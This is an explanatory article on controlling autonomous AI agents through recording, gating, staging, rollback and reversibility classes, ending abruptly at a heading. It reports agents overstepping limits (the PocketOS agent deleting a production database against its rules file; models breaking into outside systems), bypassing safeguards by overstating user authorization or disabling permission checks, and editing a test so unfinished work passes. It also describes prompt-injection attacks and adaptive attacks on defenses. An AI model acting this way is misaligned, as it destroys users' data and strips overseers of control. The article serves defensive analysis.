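# Controlling what autonomous AI agents do: observing, correcting and reversing their actions

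## How an agent's action comes about and where it can be controlled

An AI agent is a language model with software around it that lets it choose and carry out actions through tools. The model alone only takes in and produces text, so it can explain how to delete a file but can't delete one. If it is connected to a tool that runs commands on a computer, and the results are fed back to it, it can delete the file, read any error message and try to fix the problem. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines millions of interactions with the company's Claude models. It reports that the uses of agents range from email triage to cyber espionage, and that the company's coding agent works on its own for longer than it used to.

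Engineers call the software around the model the harness. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) read the source code of eleven coding agents for *Harness Engineering* and summarize the idea as "an agent is a model plus a harness". Anthropic's documentation, quoted in *What makes a harness a harness* (2026), describes Claude Code as the harness and Claude as the model inside it. The harness assembles the text that the model sees, offers it tools, runs its tool calls and can refuse them. Harnesses differ greatly in how much they refuse. The smallest one that Barbaste and colleagues examined, Mini-SWE-Agent, has about 100 lines of code, and its only safety features are limits on cost and on the number of steps. OpenAI's Codex CLI has policy rules, a second model that reviews requests for approval, and a sandbox, which limits the files and network connections that a command can reach.

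The same model can behave differently in different harnesses. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, cite a test of 50 mobile programming tasks on which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% in one harness and 12% in another. They also cite preliminary experiments in which OpenAI measured how readily its models broke into computer systems outside their assigned task. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when OpenAI replaced its research setup with the harness and standing instructions used in its products. The instructions changed along with the harness, so that figure doesn't isolate the effect of enforced limits.

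External state is everything outside an agent that it can change, including files, databases, bank balances, access rights and what other people know. A consequential action changes external state in a way someone would care about if the change were wrong. For example, emailing a file to a customer is consequential, but listing the files in a folder usually isn't.

### One tool call from start to finish

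*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks Codex to add an architecture diagram to a project's README, the file that introduces the project to newcomers. The harness builds a prompt from its standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the sandbox and of when to ask permission, the name of the current folder, and the user's request. Information enters the process through this prompt, and more enters with every result.

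The model then proposes a call. Its output contains a structured request with an identifier, the name of a tool (here `shell`, which runs commands), the command (`cat README.md`, which prints the file's contents), and the folder to run it in. Nothing has happened to the computer yet. Anthropic's *How tool use works* says the model "never runs anything on its own"; other code has to pick up the request and act on it. Before the call is executed, a harness can check it, block it, or ask a person.

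If the harness runs the command, it appends the output to the prompt under the same identifier and queries the model again. The cycle repeats until the model writes a message to the user instead of another tool call. One user request can lead to hundreds of calls.

Printing a file does not change external state. A later call in the same task writes to the file, which changes state on only one machine. If the agent then publishes the new version, colleagues read it, an automatic system may build software from it, and a customer may act on what it describes. These reactions happen outside the harness, which may never detect them.

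In Codex, as Bolin describes it, the `shell` tool that prints a README can also erase a disk, so a check based only on the tool's name can't separate harmless calls from destructive ones. The Codex sandbox covers only that built-in tool. Tools that a user connects through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking agents to outside services, have to enforce their own limits, so part of the control lies with whoever runs those services.

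### Where people can intervene

Six kinds of control act at different points on this path.

| Control | What it does | Where it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | Keeps an ordered, linked account of the run (a trace) | At every step |
| Gating | Allows, blocks or escalates a proposed call | Between proposal and execution |
| Staging | Makes changes in a copy and holds outward effects until someone or something has checked the whole task | Before changes become lasting or visible to others (the commit) |
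| Stopping | Halts or redirects the agent | While the loop is running |
| Rollback | Restores recorded earlier state | After external state has changed |
| Compensation | Offsets an action with a new one, such as a refund | After the change, where restoring is impossible or not enough |

None of these controls works well alone, and most of them depend on a record of what happened. Without a record of what the user asked for and what the agent has already done, a gate can only check each call in isolation. Someone who stops an agent halfway through a task needs a list of the calls that have already run, because stopping doesn't reverse them. Compensation requires a record of who received what. The model's prompt is a poor substitute for such a record. Bolin explains that when a conversation grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter version.

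Rollback requires the earlier state itself, not just a log of actions, and that state must be saved before the call runs. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, finds that rollback is the rarest capability and that undoing outside effects, such as payments and deletions, is rarer still. The survey traces this gap to the moment of action, because a system that records nothing usable then cannot roll back later, even in principle. Even with a saved copy, *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three requirements for exact restoration: the record of the earlier state must be complete, the party restoring it must be able to write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state.

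Staging needs a gate at its end, because a staged change that goes through automatically is only delayed. Good rollback makes gating easier. If a saved copy can actually repair a bad edit, the gate can let edits through automatically and reserve human review for payments and messages.

Gates also have two layers, which can fail separately. A sandbox limits what a process can technically reach, while permissions determine what the agent may do within that boundary without asking. Gertler and colleagues note that a perfectly isolated agent can still destroy the work inside its own folder, and that an approval policy cannot contain a process that has escaped its sandbox. The agent must not be able to alter either layer or the record of its actions. Gertler and colleagues give the example of an agent that edits a test so that it accepts unfinished work, gives a new tool write access, and then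 switches off the approval step for that tool. Each change might look minor in a log, but together they remove the controls.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted its production database, the live one that customers relied on. The agent was built into the code editor Cursor and was running Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship model. The company's founder, Crane, published his account on X the next day, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Railway, which hosted the database, responded a few days later with Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The two accounts agree on the command that deleted the database but differ on some of the surrounding circumstances.

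The agent was doing a routine job in a test environment (engineers call this a "staging environment", which is different from staging as a control). It ran into a credential mismatch and set out to fix it by deleting a volume, Railway's unit of storage. Nobody had asked it to delete anything or planted instructions in what it read (prompt injection); both accounts describe the deletion as the agent's own attempt at a repair. In an interview for ServiceNow's *Learnings from when an AI agent goes rogue*, Crane showed the project's rules file, which prohibited destructive commands that the user had not requested. But a rules file is only text that the model reads. At this step, the harness did not enforce a permission rule that would apply however the model interpreted that text.

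To carry out the deletion, the agent needed an access token, a string of characters that works as a password for programs. It found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, without knowing that it could also delete volumes. There was no limit on which files the agent could read or on what the token could do.

Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about how far Railway's tokens can be restricted. Crane wrote that the tokens have no scopes and that each is in effect a master key. Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds, including tokens for a single project or environment, but concedes that the steps for creating a token didn't make the right choice obvious. Both accounts can be largely right. A token confined to the test environment would have protected the live data. But this token was for managing domains, and if those domains belonged to the live service,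 a token confined to the live environment might still have been able to delete the volume. Crane wanted tokens limited by type of operation, and among the options Abdelwahab lists, only the one for third-party apps has permissions that granular.

The agent then sent a single command to Railway's programming interface (API) to run `volumeDelete`. By Crane's account, Cursor advertises guardrails that can stop commands destructive to production systems. They didn't stop this one, and Railway's API didn't ask for confirmation, so neither side had a working gate. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) reports that the volume had the same name in the test and live environments. The agent wrote afterwards that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. A gate that looked up which environment the volume belonged to could have checked that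 guess.

Delaying the deletion would also have worked, and Railway already had a way to do it. Deletions made through its web dashboard took effect after 48 hours, and the customer could undo them during that time. But the agent used the API, where deletions took effect immediately.

Crane had no chance to stop the deletion. It took nine seconds, and although he was watching the screen, he understood what had gone wrong only when text messages began arriving about systems going down. If an action takes a single call and has an immediate effect, it cannot be interrupted after the call is made.

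Rollback was the only option left. Crane wrote that Railway kept the volume's backups in the volume itself, so they disappeared with it, and the newest copy he could restore was three months old. Abdelwahab says Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site, whether or not a customer sets up backups, and that the deletion had made backups look unavailable in the customer's interface. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover anything.

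The data could be recovered. Abdelwahab states that the customer is back "with all their data", and Crane confirmed the recovery in a post that Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reproduces with the date 27 April. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, dates the post to Sunday the 26th and reports that both Crane and Railway's chief executive said the recovery took 30 minutes once the chief executive had stepped in. The three-month gap in Crane's first account was therefore temporary. The copy had existed all along, but for most of two days the people who needed it either didn't know that or couldn't reach anyone able to restore it.

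In the meantime PocketOS ran on the old backup, and Crane spent Saturday helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Customers who had joined within the past three months were missing from the restored database, but the payment company Stripe was still billing them because its records had not been rolled back. On Saturday morning, people had turned up to collect cars from firms that had no record of them. The later recovery gave those firms their data, but compensation was the most anyone could offer for the disruption that morning.

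The agent's written "confession", which listed the rules it had broken, drew much of the attention, but it is weak evidence of why the agent acted. A model asked to explain itself produces a plausible explanation whether or not it matches what led to the action, so ServiceNow is right to recommend session logs instead. ServiceNow, which sells software for controlling agents, also concludes that the model "didn't fail". That goes too far, because the model deleted something nobody had asked it to delete, against written instructions. It's fairer to say that the model made a bad choice and no other layer caught it.

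### How likely is a mistake, and what can anyone do about it?

If the agent had deleted the volume through Railway's dashboard, its guess about the test environment would still have been wrong, but Crane would have had 48 hours to undo the deletion.

How likely an action is to be wrong depends on the model, its instructions and the information it has. That is separate from what anyone can do once it is wrong, which depends on saved copies, delays, access rights and who has already reacted. Waghmare and Sufi similarly treat the scope for recovery as separate from the model's confidence, the severity of the harm and permission to use the tool. Crane's token permitted the deletion, but under their second requirement he could not reverse it, because he needed Railway to do so.

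Improving the answer to the first question helps, but over many calls the second still matters. Suppose an agent makes 300 tool calls a day and gets one in 100,000 badly wrong (invented figures, with errors independent of one another). Over a year it makes 109,500 calls, and the chance of at least one bad error is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^109,500, or about two in three. A model ten times as reliable reduces that to roughly 10%, which is a large gain, but a backup is still needed. Crane expected to be told that he should have used a better model, and replied that he had been running the best one on sale. Railway addressed the second question by extending the 48-hour delay to deletions through the API, which doesn't make agents any less likely to guess wrong.

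## Protecting inputs and controlling actions

Nobody had tampered with what the PocketOS agent read, but attackers do this to other agents. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in material the agent will come across while it works, such as a web page, an email or a tool's output. In its response to a request for information from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Anthropic (2026) points out that the user never sees the planted text and that the agent has no reliable way to tell it from a genuine result.

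Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, give an example of prompt injection. A user asks an agent to book a tutoring session. The agent also has a health-tracking tool, which it doesn't need for this task. Someone has added an instruction to the booking service's confirmation, telling the agent to log a blood pressure reading, and the agent logs it. The damage is trivial, but a stranger who could write to the booking service has chosen one of the agent's actions. If the agent had a payment tool instead of the health tracker, the user could lose money.

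Injection works because the harness puts everything into one prompt. Markers show where the user's request ends and a tool's output begins, but the model processes it all as a single sequence, as Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*. Databases once had a similar weakness, and attackers could type database commands into an ordinary web form. Programmers solved this by fixing the structure of each command before inserting what the user had typed, as Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) recall in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*. That works because a database language's grammar separates commands from data. English has no such grammar, and models learn to follow instructions wherever they appear.

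### What the input defenses inspect

A detector is usually a small separate model that classifies text as safe or as an injection before the agent acts on it. Developers train it on ordinary text mixed with known attacks. The detectors that Anthropic pairs with its browser agent also cover hidden text, manipulated images and deceptive interface elements. Detectors are easy to add because the agent's own model doesn't have to change. But a typical detector receives only the outside text, without the user's request or any record of who has approved what.

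In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) generated 4,200 pairs of business emails. The two emails in each pair differ in a single clause, and the task was to pick out the emails that claimed authority. In a pair about a supplier contract, one email says that company policy has already authorized the recipient's email assistant to send acknowledgments, while the other says only that an automated reply would be fine. Neither contains the crude override phrases that detectors learn to recognize.

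Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian report the results as AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a higher suspicion score to a randomly chosen email that it should flag than to a randomly chosen email that it shouldn't. A perfect detector scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. Meta's detector Prompt Guard scored 0.43, and its successor Prompt Guard 2 scored 0.59.

The email doesn't show whether the company has actually authorized the assistant, so this isn't really a malfunction. A better detector with the same input could learn to spot claims of authority, but it still couldn't tell which ones are true.

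Developers can also train the agent's model to give instructions from the developer and the user priority over anything that arrives through a tool. This defense has access to the user's request, but it still can't establish whether a claim in an email is true, and the training may teach something cruder than the developers intended. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian asked an email assistant only to summarize messages, so it should not have replied to any of them. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, replied to 54.0% of the emails that claimed authority and 49.8% of the others. SecAlign, a version of the same model trained to resist injection, replied to 88.2% and 85.1%, respectively.

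Neither SecAlign nor the untrained model sent anything in response to 4,300 injections that people wrote for a public challenge. But when told to flag suspicious content, SecAlign flagged only 54.6% of the injections, while the untrained model flagged 89.8%. The training seems to have taught SecAlign to ignore familiar kinds of attack, which is less useful than noticing them. This is only one trained model, and newer ones do much better on injection tests, but those tests rarely check whether the user had authorized the action.

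CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, keeps untrusted text away from the model that plans the agent's actions. Suppose a user writes, "Send the March report to Ana; her address is in the meeting notes." As *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes the design, a planning model receives only this request and writes a short program: open the notes, extract Ana's address, fetch the report, send it. A second, quarantined model reads the notes and extracts the address, but has no tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and labels every value with where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy checks the call, its arguments and their labels, and allows or denies the call.

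An attacker who adds an instruction to the notes can't add a step to the plan, because the planning model never reads the notes. But the attacker might replace Ana's address with another, and the plan would then run as written and send the report to a stranger. CaMeL therefore needs the labels as well as the separation. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) uses an altered recipient address as its example of a data flow that the labels let CaMeL block. CaMeL can block it only if someone has written a correct policy. CaMeL is also only partly an input defense, since its last step is a gate on actions.

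Because of the separation, the plan can't respond to what the agent finds. Narisetty and colleagues give the example of "read this email and, if it's a meeting request, add it to my calendar", where untrusted text has to determine an action. CaMeL handles such cases by asking the user, who may tire of giving approval. Its designers also demonstrated two ways information can leak through the program's behavior without any value crossing a labeled path.

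Estimates of CaMeL's drawbacks vary a good deal. Narisetty and colleagues cite its designers' finding that it completed 77% of tasks under attack, against 84% for an undefended agent, and used nearly three times as much text. He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, measured a loss of about 20% in usefulness and five times the text. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes the drawbacks as comparatively modest and predicts that they will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code.

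The choice of tasks probably explains part of the spread. Wang and colleagues found that most benchmarks consist of tasks that the user's request fully specifies, which makes any defense that ignores outside text look better than it is. They built a benchmark of tasks that depend on what the agent finds along the way, and none of the eight defenses they tested was trustworthy, useful and fast at the same time.

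### Attackers who adapt

Developers had mostly tested their defenses against fixed lists of attack texts. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) gave attackers a large computing budget and let them revise their attempts in response to each defense. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve published defenses tested. For most of the twelve, their developers had reported attack success rates near zero.

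Attack success rose from as little as 1% to above 95% against two defenses that reword the prompt, one by marking text according to its source and the other by repeating the user's request after the outside text. Against Meta SecAlign, which was trained to resist injection, it rose from 2% to 96%. Three of the four detectors missed more than 90% of attacks, and the fourth, PIGuard, missed 71%. Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 people, who collectively succeeded in every scenario.

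Two of the twelve defenses target jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker, and none of the twelve is a design like CaMeL. The attackers also had favorable conditions. For instance, when the automated attacker was tested against detectors, it received the detector's confidence score after each attempt. The study therefore shows that a determined attacker can get through, but it gives little evidence of how often an ordinary one does. Nasr and colleagues still think detectors are worth having against unsophisticated attacks.

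*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to an ordinary attacker, who learns only whether an attempt worked and has six rounds to revise it. The detector PIGuard had blocked every fixed attack on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, but 28.0% succeeded when the attacker could revise them. When the agent ran Gemini 2.5 Flash, 4.6% succeeded, so the underlying model matters as well as the detector.

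The wording of the user's request also mattered. On GPT-4o-mini with PIGuard, attacks succeeded 54.2% of the time when the user left the choice of action to outside text, as in "do all the tasks on my to-do list", and 17.3% when the request spelled everything out. In the first case, the planted text can look like another item on the list rather than an instruction to a machine.

Most of those tests used models that companies have since replaced, and newer models resist attacks far better. According to VentureBeat, attacks on Anthropic's browser agent running Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without added safeguards and 0.5% with them. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that the rate for browser agents running Opus 5, its successor, was zero across 129 scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, the success rate after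 15 attempts was 5.5% for Opus 4.8 and 2.0% for Opus 5. Kurakin and colleagues report success rates below 1% against recent Gemini models and some Claude models, using attacks collected from Gray Swan's public competition.

To test whether that meant the problem was solved, Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind then built a stronger automated attacker and ran it on 100 scenarios like the tutoring one. The most robust model they tested, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted in 87% of scenarios when the attacker had 150 tries and in 66% when it had all 320. Three leading open-weight models each resisted in 1%.

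The test was run without the defenses that Google places around its models, so a finished product should do better. The attacker's goals were also harmless, and a model that would log a stranger's blood pressure reading might still refuse to send a stranger money. On the other hand, the attacker was Gemini 4 Argon. Weaker Gemini models had almost no success against the same target, which suggests that as models improve, they will keep getting better at attacking as well as defending.

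A low attack success rate also means little without the number of attempts. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, in coding tasks: attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate after a hundred would have been about 99%. So attacks evidently kept failing in some scenarios however often they were tried, but eventually succeeded in most.

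Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that no fixed policy will ever block every attack without also blocking some legitimate actions. For any action that a rule blocks, an attacker can describe circumstances that would make it legitimate, and a rule strict enough to reject every such description will sometimes reject a true one. Their argument is informal and assumes that the agent can't check the claim when it decides. It is much weaker where the harness can look up the approval in a system that the sender of the email can't write to, though the protection then comes from checking the action against an independent record rather than from reading the email more carefully.

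### Harm without an attacker

Even a perfect input defense would not prevent the kind of failure that Anthropic puts first in its response to NIST, in which an agent that nobody has attacked or misused works properly, stays within its permissions and still does harm. In Anthropic's example, a user asks an agent to delete all of last month's emails "and all emails from a specific person". The user means only the emails that person sent last month, but the agent deletes every email from last month and every email from that person.

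Suppose the mailbox holds 400 emails from the last month and 250 from that person, with 20 in both groups. The user wanted to delete only those 20, but the agent deletes all 630 emails in either group. Deleting all 630 matches the literal wording of the request better, so a model that followed instructions more faithfully might be more likely to make this mistake.

None of the input defenses would help, because the only instruction came from the user. A detector would have nothing to flag, a model trained to rank instructions would place this one near the top, and CaMeL would build its plan from it. A gate that displayed "delete 630 emails?" would give the user a chance to notice, and a trash folder would let the user restore the messages afterwards.

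Anthropic also argues that the standard definition of a security incident excludes such cases. NIST's incident response guidance, which follows a federal statute, covers events that jeopardize the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information "without lawful authority". An agent that uses access its user granted arguably has that authority, even when it does something the user never wanted. All seven of the guidance's example incidents begin with "an attacker", and its advice on detection covers signs such as stolen credentials and unusual network traffic. An organization that monitored only for those signs would have no alert for an agent that used valid credentials to pursue the wrong goal.

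Anthropic also says that the harm in its examples falls outside confidentiality, integrity and availability. This is less convincing for the emails, since losing 610 messages someone wanted to keep looks like a loss of availability. The claim better fits another example, in which an agent barred from the personnel system works out people's salaries from budget documents, public information and offer letters, all of which it is allowed to read.

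These examples are hypothetical, but PocketOS was a real case, and there are others. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that the test environment was a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet, which made the break-ins possible. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) found that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

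Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model was the company's most robust to that date on an outside benchmark for indirect prompt injection. Yet in fewer than one in 10,000 completions during internal use, monitoring caught the model bypassing safeguards to finish the user's task. It worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized, or launched other agents with permission checks switched off. Resisting injection and respecting the limits of a request are evidently different properties, so a high score on one is not evidence of the other.

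The two kinds of failure are harder to tell apart when agents save notes for later sessions, as many do. Anthropic observes that an attacker can plant a false statement for the agent to save, and that an agent can also save its own mistaken inference. Either way, the agent may act on the note weeks later, long after any detector has cleared the original text. By then, only a check on the action itself can catch the error, whatever its source.

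### Which tools help in which case

Which tools are useful therefore depends on whether someone manipulated the agent into the action and whether anyone can reverse it.

| | Reversible action, such as editing a file that has a saved copy | Irreversible action, such as sending a confidential file to a stranger |
|---|---|---|
| Someone manipulated the agent | Input defenses make the action less likely, and a gate may block it. Rollback repairs the file. The trace helps people find and remove the planted text. | Input defenses, limits on where data may go, gates and staging can all prevent it. Afterwards only compensation remains. |
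| Nobody manipulated the agent | Rollback does most of the work, and stopping the agent early leaves less to repair. Input defenses don't help. | Gates and staging can prevent it, if the check compares the action with what the user meant. Afterwards only compensation remains. Input defenses don't help. |

Controls on actions appear in all four cells, and input defenses in only two. Anthropic similarly complains that most security testing concentrates on whether an attacker can fool the model, while the harness and the environment around it determine how much damage follows. Input defenses are still necessary. The most obvious reason is that attackers who know an action check can beat it too, but there is less evidence for this than one might expect.

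Progent is a gate that checks the name and arguments of each tool call against a set of rules. The check is ordinary software, so it can't be persuaded to make an exception. But a language model writes the rules from the user's request and may widen them as the task goes on, and an attacker might be able to influence that model. Narisetty and colleagues tested an attack on this weak point, using Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, as the agent. Standard attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% of the time with it. The attack designed to beat Progent succeeded only 2.6% of the time.

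The defense held, but Narisetty and colleagues are cautious about the result. They tried one kind of attack on one weak model, and their attempt to make the planted text look innocent to Progent may also have made it less persuasive to the agent. They didn't test an attack that needs only actions the rules already permit, which is the obvious next thing for an attacker to try. The defense also reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%, and each task needed about 15 times as many calls to a language model.

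In other tests, action checks did fail against attackers who adapt, though much less often than the detectors. In the tests by Ma and colleagues on GPT-4o-mini, 7.7% of attacks got past Progent. Against DRIFT, which limits an agent to a plan derived from the user's request, the attack success rate rose from 2.6% with fixed attacks to 6.4% with revised ones, and on Gemini 2.5 Flash from 3.9% to 9.0%. DRIFT uses a language model to judge whether text conflicts with the task, so part of it works like a detector. Ma and colleagues found that their attacks generally did better against defenses with such a component.

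AttriGuard, a system designed by He and colleagues, checks whether instructions in outside text caused the agent to propose a tool call. It runs the step again with any such instructions weakened, and blocks the call if the agent no longer proposes it. In the researchers' tests, no fixed attack succeeded. When they gave an attacker full knowledge of the system, 6.6% of attacks succeeded with Gemini 2.5 as the agent's model, while other defenses that had done well on fixed attacks let through between 29.5% and 82.0%.

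Single-digit rates compare well with 90%, but the comparison is rough. Nasr and colleagues used large budgets and hundreds of people to attack both detectors and trained models, and as of mid-2026 nobody had independently tested action checks that broadly. Action checks do seem harder to beat, because the attacker has to reach the goal through permitted actions, not just get text past a classifier. It is not yet known how much harder.

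The better reason to keep input defenses is that some harm cannot be undone later. In an example from He and colleagues, a user asks an assistant to summarize new emails and draft replies, and a planted message tells it to forward the user's passport number. They add that researchers have reported a similar weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could have leaked sensitive information without the user clicking on anything. If the email goes out, deleting it from the sent folder restores the mailbox, but an outsider has now seen the number, which rules out exact restoration under the requirements that Waghmare and Sufi set. A gate might have recognized the recipient as wrong. If it didn't, a detector that stopped the planted message at the start would have prevented a leak that backups cannot reverse.

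Some injections never produce a tool call. A passage planted in a document can distort the summary that an agent writes, and a gate on tool calls then has nothing to check. CaMeL and AttriGuard both explicitly exclude this case. If the user trusts the summary and signs a contract because of it, the consequential action is the user's own, which no harness can block.

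## What makes an action reversible

An action is reversible if someone has a record of the earlier state, the authority to restore it and enough time to do so. This depends on more than the operation itself, since Crane could have undone the PocketOS deletion himself if the agent had made it through Railway's dashboard instead of the API. If nobody states who would reverse a deletion and by when, two people can disagree about whether it is reversible and both be right. A complete claim therefore names an action, a starting state, a person and a deadline, as in "Crane can reverse this deletion until Sunday evening".

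Researchers in automated planning, who write software that finds sequences of actions leading to a goal, precisely define the part of reversibility that concerns actions and states. Faber, Morak and Chrpa (2021), in *Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming*, call an action uniformly reversible over a set of states if the same sequence of further actions undoes it whichever of those states it was taken in. If action a turns state s into a(s), one sequence π must satisfy π(a(s)) = s for every s in the set where a is possible.

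Suppose an agent sets a folder to public. If every folder it might act on was private, setting the folder back to private always undoes the change. If some were already public, no single sequence of actions restores every folder correctly, because nobody can tell the two kinds apart afterward. Recording the earlier setting solves the problem, but only if it is done before the call. The same is true of any call that overwrites an earlier value.

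The planning definition doesn't specify who must reverse the action or by when. An action counts as reversible if the sequence π exists, even if nobody has permission to run it.

### Three requirements for exact restoration

Waghmare and Sufi, of the Singapore company Two Much Labs, make reversibility depend partly on who is trying to undo the action. They call this person or agent the principal. For exact restoration, they require that a complete record exists (a version history or a copy saved before the call), that the principal can write the earlier state back without help, and that no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change. An action can meet one requirement and fail another. Suppose an agent changes the bank account into which a company pays a supplier. The audit log may contain the old account number, but if only the finance department can edit supplier details, the agent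 can't restore it. If the agent does have that permission but a payment has already gone to the wrong account, restoring the old number doesn't return the money.

Actions become harder to reverse over time. Backups expire, administrators withdraw permissions, and the longer a wrong state lasts, the more likely an outsider is to act on it.

### The five classes

Waghmare and Sufi sort tool calls into five classes, R0 to R4. The example tools below come from their tests. Three operate Git, which keeps the history of a project's files, and two operate SQLite, a database stored in a single file.

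| Class | What recovery takes | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because the call changes no external state | `git_diff_staged` displays the changes marked for the next saved version | Act |
| R1, restorable | The earlier state is on record, the principal can write it back, and nobody outside the principal's control has observed the change | `git_commit` saves a new version in the project's history | Act, then notify |
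| R2, compensable | A known further action reaches a state that the principal accepts as equivalent, at a bounded and knowable cost | `create_table` adds a table to a database | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance |
| R3, hard to recover | A human, an outside process or unlimited effort. The class also includes changes to access, credentials, availability or physical state | `git_reset` clears the list of changes marked for the next version | Ask every time |
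| R4, irreversible | Nothing is enough: the call discloses information, destroys something for good, or has another effect that nobody can recall or compensate | `write_query` runs commands that change a database's contents | Never act without explicit authorization |

A tool's class reflects the worst it can do. `write_query` is in R4 because a single command could erase every record, even though most commands do far less. More specific rules can lower the class for certain arguments, and the classifier puts any tool it doesn't recognize in R4.

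A saved copy can also lower a call's class to R1, if the harness confirms before the call that the copy exists. A database rollback could not undo updates made with `write_query`, because the tool had made each one permanent before returning. But the test harness could restore the old values when it had saved them. A saved copy cannot lower the class of a call that discloses information.

The PocketOS deletion belongs in R3 by these definitions, since Crane needed Railway's help. On the Saturday, nobody could tell him whether a usable copy existed, so R4 would have seemed just as plausible. People assign classes based on what they know about recovery, which may be very little in an emergency.

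### Hard cases

Suppose an agent posts an unreleased price list in a public channel and deletes it a minute later. The deletion restores the channel, but anyone who read the message still knows the prices. Waghmare and Sufi therefore put any intended delivery of content to outsiders in class R4, even if the sender can delete the stored message. They are more lenient about side effects. If editing a task automatically emails everyone who follows it, they classify the edit by whether the principal can undo it. This distinction is hard to maintain, because the automatic email might reveal as much as the deleted message did, and they concede that it needs clearer guidance.

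*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) classifies a sent email differently, as compensable, because the agent can send a correction. Its other three classes are actions that change nothing, reversible actions and irreversible actions. The paper examines whether an agent can still satisfy a user who changes the request halfway through a task. A correction is enough if the email gave the wrong meeting time, but not if it contained a passport number. The same tool can send both emails, so any single label for the tool will sometimes be wrong. Labelling it R4 is safer, but makes the agent ask permission more often.

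A charge that can be refunded is often R2, but not always. If an agent charges a customer $200 twice and refunds one payment, the customer has the money back within days and two extra lines on a statement. But if the second charge empties the account and the customer's rent payment bounces, the refund doesn't cover the bank's fee or resolve the problem with the landlord. Waghmare and Sufi point out that having a refund operation doesn't mean every consequence is bounded. Whether the double charge is R2 depends on the customer's bank balance, which the agent usually can't see.

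An agent can try to undo creating a table in SQLite by dropping (deleting) it. For an ordinary table, this restored the original contents and structure in both of Waghmare and Sufi's tests. If the table numbers its rows automatically, SQLite also creates an internal table to keep count, which remains, empty, after the agent drops the first. Hardly anyone would care, but the restoration is no longer exact, which is why `create_table` is in R2. In a more worrying test, someone else added a row before the agent dropped the table. Dropping it returned the database exactly to its original state but also deleted that person's row.

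The same thing happens with files. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a text file. In some cases, a second person then edited it too. They then tried three ways of undoing the agent's change, and repeated each case with four variants of the text.

| What happened after the agent's edit | Restore the whole saved file | Restore only if the file is unchanged | Merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Original restored | Original restored | Original restored |
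| Someone edited another paragraph | Later edit lost | No restoration; later edit kept | Agent's edit removed; later edit kept |
| Someone edited the same line | Later edit lost | No restoration; later edit kept | No restoration; later edit kept |

The merge compares the saved original, the agent's version and the current file, and removes only the agent's changes. If later edits overlap with those changes, it leaves the decision to a person. All four variants gave the same result in every case, but they differed only in character set and line endings. The tests therefore show ways that recovery can fail without measuring how often it does.

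The three requirements may not rule this failure out. A colleague who edits a shared file may not count as an outside party, and the saved copy is complete. Waghmare and Sufi treat preserving later work as a separate condition for any restoration, and it seems right to add it to the list.

Two of their other tests show how much an action's class depends on circumstances. The usual way to undo a Git commit, or saved version, is to step back by one. If a colleague has saved another version since, stepping back removes the colleague's version from the tip of the history and leaves the agent's in place. If the agent's version completed a merge of two lines of work, the same undo restores the files but not the markers showing that a merge was in progress. So `git_commit` is in R1 only under conditions that its label doesn't include.

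Closing a browser tab is an even clearer case, because whether it can be reversed depends on the browser and the page. Waghmare and Sufi typed drafts into web forms, closed the tab and reopened it with the browser's command. Chromium and Firefox restored unsaved text in a plain text box, but Safari didn't. None of the three restored unsaved text in an editor that allows formatting. If the page had been saving every keystroke, the draft survived in all three. The tool has the same name each time, so a reversibility class based on the name alone can't be right in every case.

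### How reliable are the labels?

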